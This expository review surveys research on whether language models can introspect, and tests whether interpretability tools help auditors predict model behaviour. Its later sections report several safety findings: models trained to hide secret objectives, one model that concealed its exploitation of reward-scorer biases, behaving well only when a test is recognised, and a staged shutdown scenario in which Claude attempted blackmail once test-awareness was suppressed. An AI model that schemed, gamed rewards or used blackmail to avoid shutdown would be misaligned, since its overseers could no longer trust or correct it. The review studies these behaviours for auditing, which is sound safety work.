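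Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent for GPT-4o trained on the same facts about Llama. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4 per cent) than Llama predicted GPT-4o (36.6 per cent), which rules out the explanation that Llama is just better at learning this kind of task.

Binder and colleagues also trained a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour to behave differently. It still predicted itself accurately, even though its training examples for self-prediction described the old behaviour. A model that had only memorised those examples would have given outdated answers.

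Later papers cite these experiments both for and against privileged access, partly because the result depended on the task. Models had an advantage in predicting simple properties of their own short answers, but not in predicting whether they would tell users what they wanted to hear, where the self-trained and cross-trained models scored 74.5 and 76.5 per cent. The models also failed to predict properties of long outputs. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) cites the paper once as evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than outsiders do, and again for the concern that an outsider could account for apparent introspection.

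Even when A predicts its own behavior better than B does, it may have learned very little about itself. Suppose A must predict the second letter of its answer to a prompt asking for the capital of France. It can work out that it would answer "Paris" and then read off the second letter, much as a person can predict her answer to a question by silently answering it. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation. It uses A's own machinery, which B lacks, but A can learn what its output would be this way without learning how it produces that output.

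### Whether resemblance explains the advantage

A might also predict itself better than other models do because none of them is as similar to A. GPT-4o and Llama come from different companies and learned from different data, so each may predict the other poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tried to control for this by including very similar models, such as two versions of OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used to start their training.

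They tested 21 open models, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

If a model assigns "the cats sleep" a hundred times the probability of "the cats sleeps", ΔDirect is log 100, or about 4.6. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English, and ΔMeta measures how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, model A's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a very similar model.

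The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model gave no further advantage. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The result was the same when the models chose the better next word in Wikipedia articles, news stories, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

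Unlike Binder and colleagues, Song and colleagues did not fine-tune their models to predict themselves, so the two results do not directly conflict. Their question may also have made introspection harder to find, because "Which sentence is better English?" is about English, and a model can answer it properly without consulting its own probabilities. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that such answers reveal those probabilities, but weaker evidence that a model could not report them if trained to.

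A near-twin's success is also open to interpretation, because the twin has almost the same internal structure as A and may predict A well by simulating itself. Either way, an overseer who has a closely related model that they trust more can ask that model instead of A.

### A stricter definition

Definitions of introspection differ in how much better than an outside observer a model must know itself. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state causes the description. This definition resembles the first two of Lindsey's criteria but omits his requirement that the influence come from inside the model.

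Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading she relied on, but she has not introspected. They therefore require the process behind the report to be more reliable than any process that a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because a model is a program, and someone with a copy and enough computing power can in principle find out anything about it. Without that limit, nothing about the model would count as private.

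Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. Temperature is a setting that determines how often the program picks a less probable token. Song, Lederman and colleagues repeated the experiment with four models from OpenAI and Google, but asked for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. When the models had to judge sentences written at clearly high or low temperatures, they were no more accurate about their own sentences than about other models', and no better than guessing.

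Temperature is a hard case because the program applies it after the last layer, so the activations that produce a token do not contain it. A model might have one advantage over outsiders, since it could check whether it had given the chosen words a low probability. These models showed no sign of doing so. But temperature is set outside the network, so it is not the best test of whether a model knows what happens inside it.

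### Training models to describe their own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the self-trained and cross-trained test to the internals of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked about the model's features, here meaning directions in its activations that respond to a particular kind of text. For example, a good description of a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" is "city names". The researchers inserted each feature into an explainer model's input, where a word's representation would normally go, and trained the explainer to produce the description that automated interpretability tools had given.

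They trained several explainers, including Llama 3.1 8B itself, and tested them on new features. A language model scored each description from 0 to 100 for similarity to the reference description. The explainers also described whole sets of activations, which they had never seen in training. For these, the researchers measured the correlation between the real activity and the activity predicted from the description, where 1 is perfect.

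| Explainer | Similarity to reference description | Correlation on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with help | 74.1 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 0.21 |

The much larger Llama did worse than the target even after Li and colleagues trained a conversion step to translate the target's activations into Llama's format. Without that training, Llama's correlation on whole activations was only 0.13. The target also learned faster. With 0.8 per cent of the training data, it reached 71 per cent of its final similarity score, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own final score, which was lower. Faster learning could mean producing fewer reference descriptions, which take a lot of work.

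The table also shows that the target's predecessor explained the target about as well as the target explained itself, so this advantage seems to come from having similar activations, as Li and colleagues suggest. The task also differs from introspection, because the researchers give the explainer a feature from outside, and the explainer is a retrained copy that describes the original. A model that does well is reading a sample of activations in a format it already uses. Geiping therefore places the method halfway between self-report and an external decoding tool.

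Another of their tasks used the planted hints from tests of written reasoning. The explainer saw a multiple-choice question with a hint and had to predict whether and how Qwen3 8B's answer would change without the hint. A trained Qwen got the whole prediction right 83.4 per cent of the time, and a trained Llama 3.1 8B did so 58.1 per cent of the time. Before training, Qwen was right 8.9 per cent of the time and predicted a change in 8.6 per cent of cases. Models that fail to mention hints can therefore learn to report how hints influence them, although a model could do this by simulating how it would answer without the hint.

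### When the model changes and the labels do not

Training a model to explain itself usually changes its behaviour too, so the labels in its training examples go out of date. Geiping argues that outdated labels teach the wrong skill. If a label describes an internal state the model no longer has, the model cannot produce that label by consulting its current state, so training rewards it for guessing from the text, as an outsider would.

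Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what happens in such cases. They recorded how the original Qwen3 8B answered questions with and without a hint, and trained it to say how removing the hint would change its answer. All the labels described the original model. The training penalised two things:

loss = error in the explanations + λ × drift from the original behaviour

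The number λ sets how strongly the training holds the model's behaviour in place. The behaviour still drifted somewhat, which created cases that could separate memory from self-knowledge. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B either way. The label for this question would be "my answer would change to B", but the true report is now "my answer would stay the same".

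On new questions where the original and trained models disagreed, the trained model's explanation matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent when the model judged the conduct of people in Reddit stories, which varied in whether the user appeared as the narrator. It was 63 per cent when the model predicted whether it would refuse a request, which depends on a whole written reply. The researchers checked that the new behaviour had not just become easier for any explainer to predict. With λ at zero, explanations instead matched the original model better.

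Guo and colleagues suggest that the labels have to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training. While most labels are correct, the model may fit them efficiently by drawing on its own behaviour, and it then does the same where the labels are wrong. Labels from a different model that behaves similarly could also produce the effect, which is hard to explain if training only stores facts about one model. But keeping the labels close may not be enough, because some results from varying the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model) went against this.

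To test whether behaviour and explanation shared any mechanisms, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another at many layers and token positions. Changes that moved the answer also tended to move the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained with λ at zero. The coupled model's explanations are therefore unlikely to come from an entirely separate store of facts. Self-simulation would also produce this result, because a model that simulates its answer has to use the same mechanisms it uses to answer.

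### Hidden preferences

Predicting an answer requires less self-knowledge than explaining why one option beat another. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore gave models reasons for choosing that nobody had stated to them. They invented 100 agents, such as Macbeth choosing between flats, and gave each a random set of five weights from −100 to 100. The weights determine how good an option *x* is for the agent:

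U(x) = Σ pᵢ × (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight on attribute *i*, and the fraction puts the attribute on a scale from 0 to 1. Take an agent who buys washing machines and has a weight of +60 on noise, which ranges from 40 to 80 decibels, and −100 on price, which ranges from £200 to £1,000. The experiments used five attributes, but two are enough to show the calculation:

| | Noise | Price | U |
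|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 70 dB, or 0.75 | £600, or 0.50 | 60 × 0.75 − 100 × 0.50 = −5 |
| Machine B | 50 dB, or 0.25 | £400, or 0.25 | 60 × 0.25 − 100 × 0.25 = −10 |

The agent picks machine A, although it is louder and more expensive. Someone relying on common sense would predict the opposite, so common sense cannot explain success on tasks like this.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them any weights. They asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they weighed each attribute. They made each request in a new conversation, so the models could not look back at their choices. To find the weights the models actually used, the researchers fitted a statistical model to a further set of choices.

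The correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. Without the fine-tuning, the same models' reports barely correlated with those weights (0.10 and −0.01). Training the models to report the correct weights for half of the agents raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below what Morris and colleagues found when people chose between homes. For new agents, where the models relied on preferences they already had, the training also raised the correlations, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

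Plunkett and colleagues concede that the models may not have introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may have had two separate effects, making the model choose as Macbeth would and making it describe his preferences correctly. Its reports would then be accurate without being caused by the preferences they describe, a problem that Morris and Plunkett named causal bypassing.

Comparing self-trained and cross-trained models is of little use here, because training an outsider on Macbeth's choices would also give it Macbeth's preferences, and it would then be reporting on itself. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether the report depends on the preferences.

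### Comparing the parts that decide with the parts that report

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open Qwen3 models, whose internals they could examine. They trained the models only on choices, using adapters, which are small sets of added weights that leave the original ones unchanged. At two points in training, they measured how well the 32-billion-parameter model's choices matched the intended weights (decision performance) and how well its reports matched the weights it used in its choices (faithfulness):

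| | After 1,000 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model therefore learned to choose well long before it could describe how it chose, although nobody trained it to give such descriptions. If learning to choose automatically taught the model to describe its choices, we would expect the two abilities to develop together. Smaller models never learned to describe how they chose, and those with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness scores, which the researchers cannot fully explain.

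They attribute the delay to where in the network the preferences are stored. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, they found that the later version of the model relied on layers five or six positions earlier than the first version did. If the circuits that put information into words take their input from the middle of the network, preferences stored after that point can affect the model's choices but not its reports. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more faithful reports than training all of them, as this explanation predicts.

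Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a test of grounding that would not depend on reading the reports. They took the early, unfaithful version and the late, faithful version, and trained a small new adapter on top of each for a character that neither had seen. They made 32 such pairs in which both models chose well but only one reported accurately. For every component of an adapter, they estimated how much it contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. This gives two long lists of scores, *u* and *v*, which they compared using cosine similarity:

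similarity = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²)

With three components, scores of (3, 4, 0) for choosing and (0, 4, 3) for reporting give a similarity of 16 / (5 × 5), or 0.64. A similarity of 1 means both tasks depend on the components in the same proportions, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

The faithful models averaged 0.34 and the unfaithful ones 0.08. For reporting, the adapter mattered most at layer 38 in both groups. For choosing, it mattered most at layer 38 in the faithful models but at layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. Since the scores only estimate causal effects, the researchers also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task they recovered. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share.

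This is better evidence of grounding than an accurate report, but only for the two groups as a whole. Scores varied widely among the faithful models, and some overlapped with those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", meaning that its reports are true but do not come from the preferences behind its choices. In these pairs, the faithful models were all built on the late version and the unfaithful ones on the early version, so some other difference between the versions could explain part of the gap.

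### Facts about the model or access to it

One objection to all these training studies is that they may teach a model facts about itself without giving it any access to its own states. Stored facts do not easily explain the models whose predictions followed changes in their behaviour, since those facts would have gone out of date. It is harder to rule out that a model learns a behaviour and a matching self-description in parallel. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) describes work by Bozoukov and colleagues on models that learn, for example, to take risks and then describe themselves as risk-seeking. A single direction in the activations, specific to that content, can capture the effect. A direction that both encourages risky choices and makes the word "risky" more likely would produce a true report without the model representing anything about its own tendencies.

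The results on hidden preferences make it unlikely that choosing and reporting are completely separate in the faithful models. They are consistent with both tasks using the same stored weights. If they do, a report of a weight is grounded in that weight, but it still would not describe how the model rescales the attributes and adds them up.

Shared machinery does not establish privileged access either, because an outsider might describe the model equally well by some other means. Mayne and colleagues' observers gained nearly as much from explanations by other models that had given the same answer as from the model's own. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) combines training with internal analysis and finds that components that report artificial changes also help to report signals that arise in normal processing. That makes the anomaly detectors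 found in injection experiments look somewhat more useful, but it does not settle whether the model has privileged access. According to the paper, testing for that would require training a different model to predict the same responses.

All of this training needs correct answers, which researchers obtained by choosing the weights themselves, rerunning the model on altered inputs or using interpretability tools. Self-reports would be most valuable where no such answers exist. Reports about preferences that nobody had trained also improved, which is the most encouraging result here, but those reports were still about weighing five listed attributes. Li and colleagues recommend checking self-explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

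## What looking inside the model adds to watching it from outside

An auditor who distrusts a model's account of itself can watch what the model does instead. But a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. That leaves the auditor with the model's activations and weights to examine, which is the usual argument for interpretability as a safety method. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to audits for hidden objectives, where a model's explanations may not describe the computation behind its behaviour. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued more broadly in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people should understand AI systems before those systems become far more powerful.

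Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability in 2025 as reductionist, because it tries to explain a complex system from its smallest parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject this criticism in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They argue that scientists find mechanisms in cells, organs and whole ecosystems, and that no level is more mechanistic than the others, so researchers can explain a network at whatever level suits their purpose. They also think it is misleading to contrast the study of mechanisms with the study of behaviour. Correct answers alone do not identify a procedure, since several procedures can produce the same answers, but a pattern of errors can rule out many candidates, and researchers use behaviour to work out which mechanisms to look for.

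This reply is a reason to pursue interpretability, but it doesn't show that present tools achieve its aim. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to judging methods by whether they help with practical problems. By that standard, a tool has to help an investigator do something she could not do as well by questioning and watching the model. Two benchmarks from 2026 test this by asking an investigator to predict what a model will do, with and without tools.

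### What the tools output

Suppose a model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to whether someone should buy it. Gradient attribution gives each word of the description a score, perhaps 2.34 for "BMW" and 1.56 for "2020". The score measures how strongly the decision would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent that word:

score(t) = ‖ ∂(logit(yes) − logit(no)) / ∂e(t) ‖

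Here e(t) is the list of numbers for token *t*, and a logit is the raw score the model gives a word before converting scores to probabilities. A variant, relevance patching (RelP), changes how the calculation runs back through the layers.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Its user can see which features are active at a word, each with a short description written by another program. Circuit tracing links such features into a graph, like the one for Haiku's sum.

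Other tools describe a model's activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of an activation, and it is trained by trying to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

### Planted rules and controlled explanations

To test a tool for looking inside a model fairly, researchers have to know what an investigator could learn without it. If an investigator could learn a model's rule by asking it, a tool that reveals the same rule adds nothing. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. They controlled for it by deciding in advance what each model would write about itself.

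Researchers made 720 versions of the small open model Gemma 2 2B and trained each to follow a randomly drawn rule. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of a case's ten attributes to reach a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violated a policy. A policy rule might depend on whether oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule more than 95 per cent of the time.

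A third of the models learned to add a truthful reason to each answer, such as "because logging = Off". Another third learned to give reasons from a different rule that used none of the same attributes. The rest learned only to give answers. To get a reason, the researchers began the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue.

The investigator, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, received ten cases with the model's decisions. In some runs, it also received either the model's reasons or one tool's output for the same cases. It then wrote its best guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 used that guess to predict the model's decisions in 90 new cases. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

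| What the investigator saw besides ten decisions | Models with no explanation | Models with truthful explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

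Truthful explanations were at least as useful as any tool. When the explanations were false or absent, gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools gave no reliable benefit, and the investigator sometimes did slightly worse with circuit tracing than with no tool. The margins of error are about two points either way, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

RelP helped much more with finding the attributes that mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which falls if the investigator misses relevant attributes or names irrelevant ones. For models without explanations, RelP raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. But an investigator can know that price matters without knowing the price at which the decision changes. For rules with four attributes, every LLM investigator correctly predicted between about 57 and 61 per cent of decisions, compared with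 about 50 per cent by guessing.

To find out why gradients helped, the researchers measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on whether an attribute belonged to the rule. The share was 55.5 per cent for RelP, 19.0 per cent for plain gradients and at most 2.3 per cent for the other tools they analysed. One of these, the logit lens, converts activations from the middle of the model directly into words. For this tool, 46.8 per cent of the variation depended simply on which attribute was being scored. Such a tool mostly shows that the model is processing a car's brand, which the investigator can already see in the prompt. A gradient is closer to a counterfactual test, because it estimates how the decision would change if the input changed.

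The poor results for the other tools could partly reflect how GPT-5.1 used them. For example, the researchers had to cut the circuit traces to about 200,000 tokens to fit them into its input. But when they checked the sparse autoencoder scores directly, they found that the scores separated relevant from irrelevant attributes no better than chance. The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code, spend about 25 hours trying to build a better investigator. After 78 experiments, it had improved on RelP by only one or two points.

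Pando's models are small, their rules are artificial, and the investigator could not choose which cases to see. Its truthful explanations are also unusual, because the researchers wrote both the decisions and the reasons from the same rule. This makes the reasons faithful by design, but there is no evidence that they are grounded. A model retrained only on new decisions might still give the old reasons.

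### A ceiling on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions:

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

*D* is the set of decisions the investigator has seen, *V* is the model's explanation, and *W* is the tool's output. *X* is a new case, and *Y* is the model's decision on it. Acc\* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the information in brackets. The last term, *I*, is conditional mutual information. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. It is measured in nats, and an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision contains about 0.693 nats of uncertainty.

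Suppose a tool supplies 0.02 nats of information about each new decision. The square root of half that amount is 0.1, so the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, for example from 75 to 85 per cent. If the explanation already determines every decision, no uncertainty remains and the limit is zero.

The proof uses the fact that a tool can improve a prediction only by changing the probability the predictor gives to "yes", so the gain in accuracy cannot exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits the size of the change by the amount of information the tool provides.

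The limit applies to an ideal predictor. GPT-5.1 is not one, so a tool could help it infer more from the ten decisions without supplying new information. One baseline was a simple program that sampled decision trees fitting the ten decisions and took a majority vote, without looking inside the model. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three groups. RelP beat it by at most about three points, and by only 0.2 when the explanations were false. A better investigator might therefore have found part of what gradients added without looking inside the model. However, the program was designed for rules that are decision trees, and real auditors would rarely know the form of the rule in advance.

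### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, a larger relative of Pando's models, to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from zero up to, but not including, the first value and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the parameters *a* and *b* and changed nothing else, it made the error in 1 of 30 runs, so the original names had apparently misled it.

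*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of such cases with an automated system called CHIVE. The system ran a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out surprising behaviour and then edited the prompts to find its cause. Each edit became a claim that making it would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. The false claims were hard to dismiss, since Opus had selected those edits as possible causes.

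A predictor then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also call one tool up to five times. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) was:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
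| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse at predicting. The result was the same when Qwen3 8B was the target model. More tool calls, more words per call and a night of automated prompt tuning did not change the result.

The predictors used the tools' output, sometimes to good effect. Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. One claim was that Gemma would make this mistake more or less often if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that only encode it, and the predictor correctly concluded that the added requirement would make no difference.

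In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned other famous streamers. When given only the transcript, the predictor had leaned slightly towards the right answer, that changing the default would affect which channel Gemma looked up. The descriptions led it to predict that the change would have no effect.

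The tool outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims and found only three where a description from the natural-language autoencoder stated that one caused the other. Weaker clues were common, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the transcript. Adding them to the predictor's estimates changed the AUROC by 0.001.

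This fits the pattern in Pando, where listing what a model represented was much less useful than measuring what its decision depended on. But CHIVE did not test gradient methods, so it cannot show whether they would have helped. It also barred any tool that changes the prompt or the activations, because a predictor could have used one to run something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict.

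### Training a model on its own counterfactuals

Karvonen and colleagues also used these claims to train Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 397B to predict, from their own transcripts, whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Both models became much better at predicting new cases, including some from red-teaming scenarios unlike the training conversations. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts from outside.

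The ability also carried over to planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Before this training, when a user gave Qwen3 8B an opinion about a Reddit story, the model always said that its verdict would change without the opinion. After training, it said so in 82 per cent of the cases where the verdict did change and in 9 per cent of those where it did not. The larger model improved less in practice because it still rarely said that its verdict would change. In the same test, it identified only 11 per cent of the real changes.

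Training the models to write explanations of their behaviour worked less well. On new cases, their explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

To test for privileged access, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same number of claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that the same two models had an advantage in predicting themselves on planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that a model needs more training data to benefit from inside information when the behaviour is varied. A model can therefore learn to predict itself well without any sign that it knows more about itself than an outside model trained to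 predict it.

### Why hidden quirks are easier to find

The same kinds of tools have succeeded in auditing games, where researchers train a model to hide something, such as a secret objective or a forbidden word, and then test whether a tool helps an auditor find it. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from how the behaviour gets into the model. Narrow training tends to leave concepts in the activations that are unrelated to the prompt. An auditor looking for a secret word can list the concepts active just before the model replies and check for one that appears nowhere in the conversation.

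A natural mistake usually leaves no such trace. In the script example, the words "max" and "min" caused the error. The model and the investigator already had those words, so finding them in the activations would not show that they were the cause. Pando's rules were planted too, but every prompt contained every attribute they used, which may be why most tools failed there as well.

The tool may also contribute less to success in an auditing game than it appears to. Zhong and colleagues point out that these games do not usually control what the model will reveal or limit how often the auditor may question it, so an auditor might have found the secret just by asking. Auditing a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave would still be more like these games than like CHIVE, and tools that detect out-of-place concepts could help there.

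### Which states a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which examines why some of a model's internal states reach its self-reports and others do not. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the activations there would affect the model's final activations, at the same word and later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts:

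J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

Applying J to an activation and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to use, now or later. The researchers call combinations of a few such word patterns the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations.

They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the list. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, Claude answered "Rugby". They then took activation patterns for whole concepts, like those Lindsey injected, and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new item among Claude's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainders, even though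 the remainders made up about 93 per cent of the variation.

This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects patterns that make the model say particular words. Tests in which the word never appears in the answer are more informative. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered 8, but replacing "spider" with "ant" in its J-space changed the answer to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the part of the representation inside the J-space changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the part outside it did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped that swap from affecting the J-space.

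Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that removing the J-space's contents left Claude fluent and able to answer multiple-choice questions but reduced its multi-step reasoning to near zero. The researchers also replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude read a Spanish passage. Claude then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Claude's report about the language and its use of the language therefore depended on different representations.

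A state may also become reportable only because someone asks about it. Claude can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, breaking each at about the right place, without any number appearing in its J-space. When researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and Claude answered 46. Altering those numbers changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where Claude broke lines. Claude could therefore report the length correctly using a representation that it did not use to break lines.

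This may explain Haiku's false account of how it adds. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers, so the result of each step was available to report, but the process that produced it may not have been. If Haiku's table of last digits works as automatically as line-breaking, the model could report the digits it adds but would have to get its description of the method from elsewhere. The experiments did not test this explanation.

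Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens in safety audits. One model had learned in training to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but never in a comparison model without the hidden aim. Out-of-place concepts like these make planted quirks easier to find.

The researchers' most direct support for looking inside a model comes from a staged scenario with an ordinary model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working as an email assistant, the model learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed a set of words connected with tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it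 said the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. It still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, so its refusals did not depend only on recognising a test. Watching only the original runs would not have shown that the model could attempt blackmail.

Suggestive words alone are weaker evidence, because the lens doesn't show how they relate to one another. A list with "threat" and "leverage" could come from a model that is planning blackmail or from one that has noticed the opportunity and rejected it. The lens also works best for concepts named by a single word. Finding nothing suspicious is even less informative, since Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space, as producing fluent Spanish does.

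### Problems nobody thought to test for

Both benchmarks give the investigator a question to answer. In Pando, the investigator knows that a rule decides between yes and no, and can see all ten attributes. In CHIVE, someone has already noticed the behaviour and proposed a cause. Neither benchmark measures whether a tool could alert an auditor to a problem nobody had suspected, which is one of the main reasons to look inside a model.

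Some researchers defend tools for looking inside a model as a source of hypotheses for other methods to check. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, each model's first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60 per cent of attempts. A capable model could therefore often have made the tool's suggestions from the description alone.

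The CHIVE benchmark covers only behaviour that someone has already noticed and described. Karvonen and colleagues accept that scanning many transcripts for unusual tool outputs is a different and valuable use, which the benchmark does not test. It also leaves out questions that no edit to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. Investigators need tools most for these questions, but have the fewest ways to check what the tools show. Because a small sample measures rare behaviour poorly, CHIVE excludes behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30 per cent of runs, which would rule out a dangerous fault that appeared once in ten thousand conversations.

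## The argument that reliability is enough

A doctor or official who uses an AI system usually knows even less about how it works than the investigators in Pando and CHIVE did. Several philosophers argue that people may still rely on a system that has proved reliable, even if no one can explain it. They developed the argument mainly for software that does one narrow medical task, such as finding tumours in scans.

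### What it means for a system to be opaque

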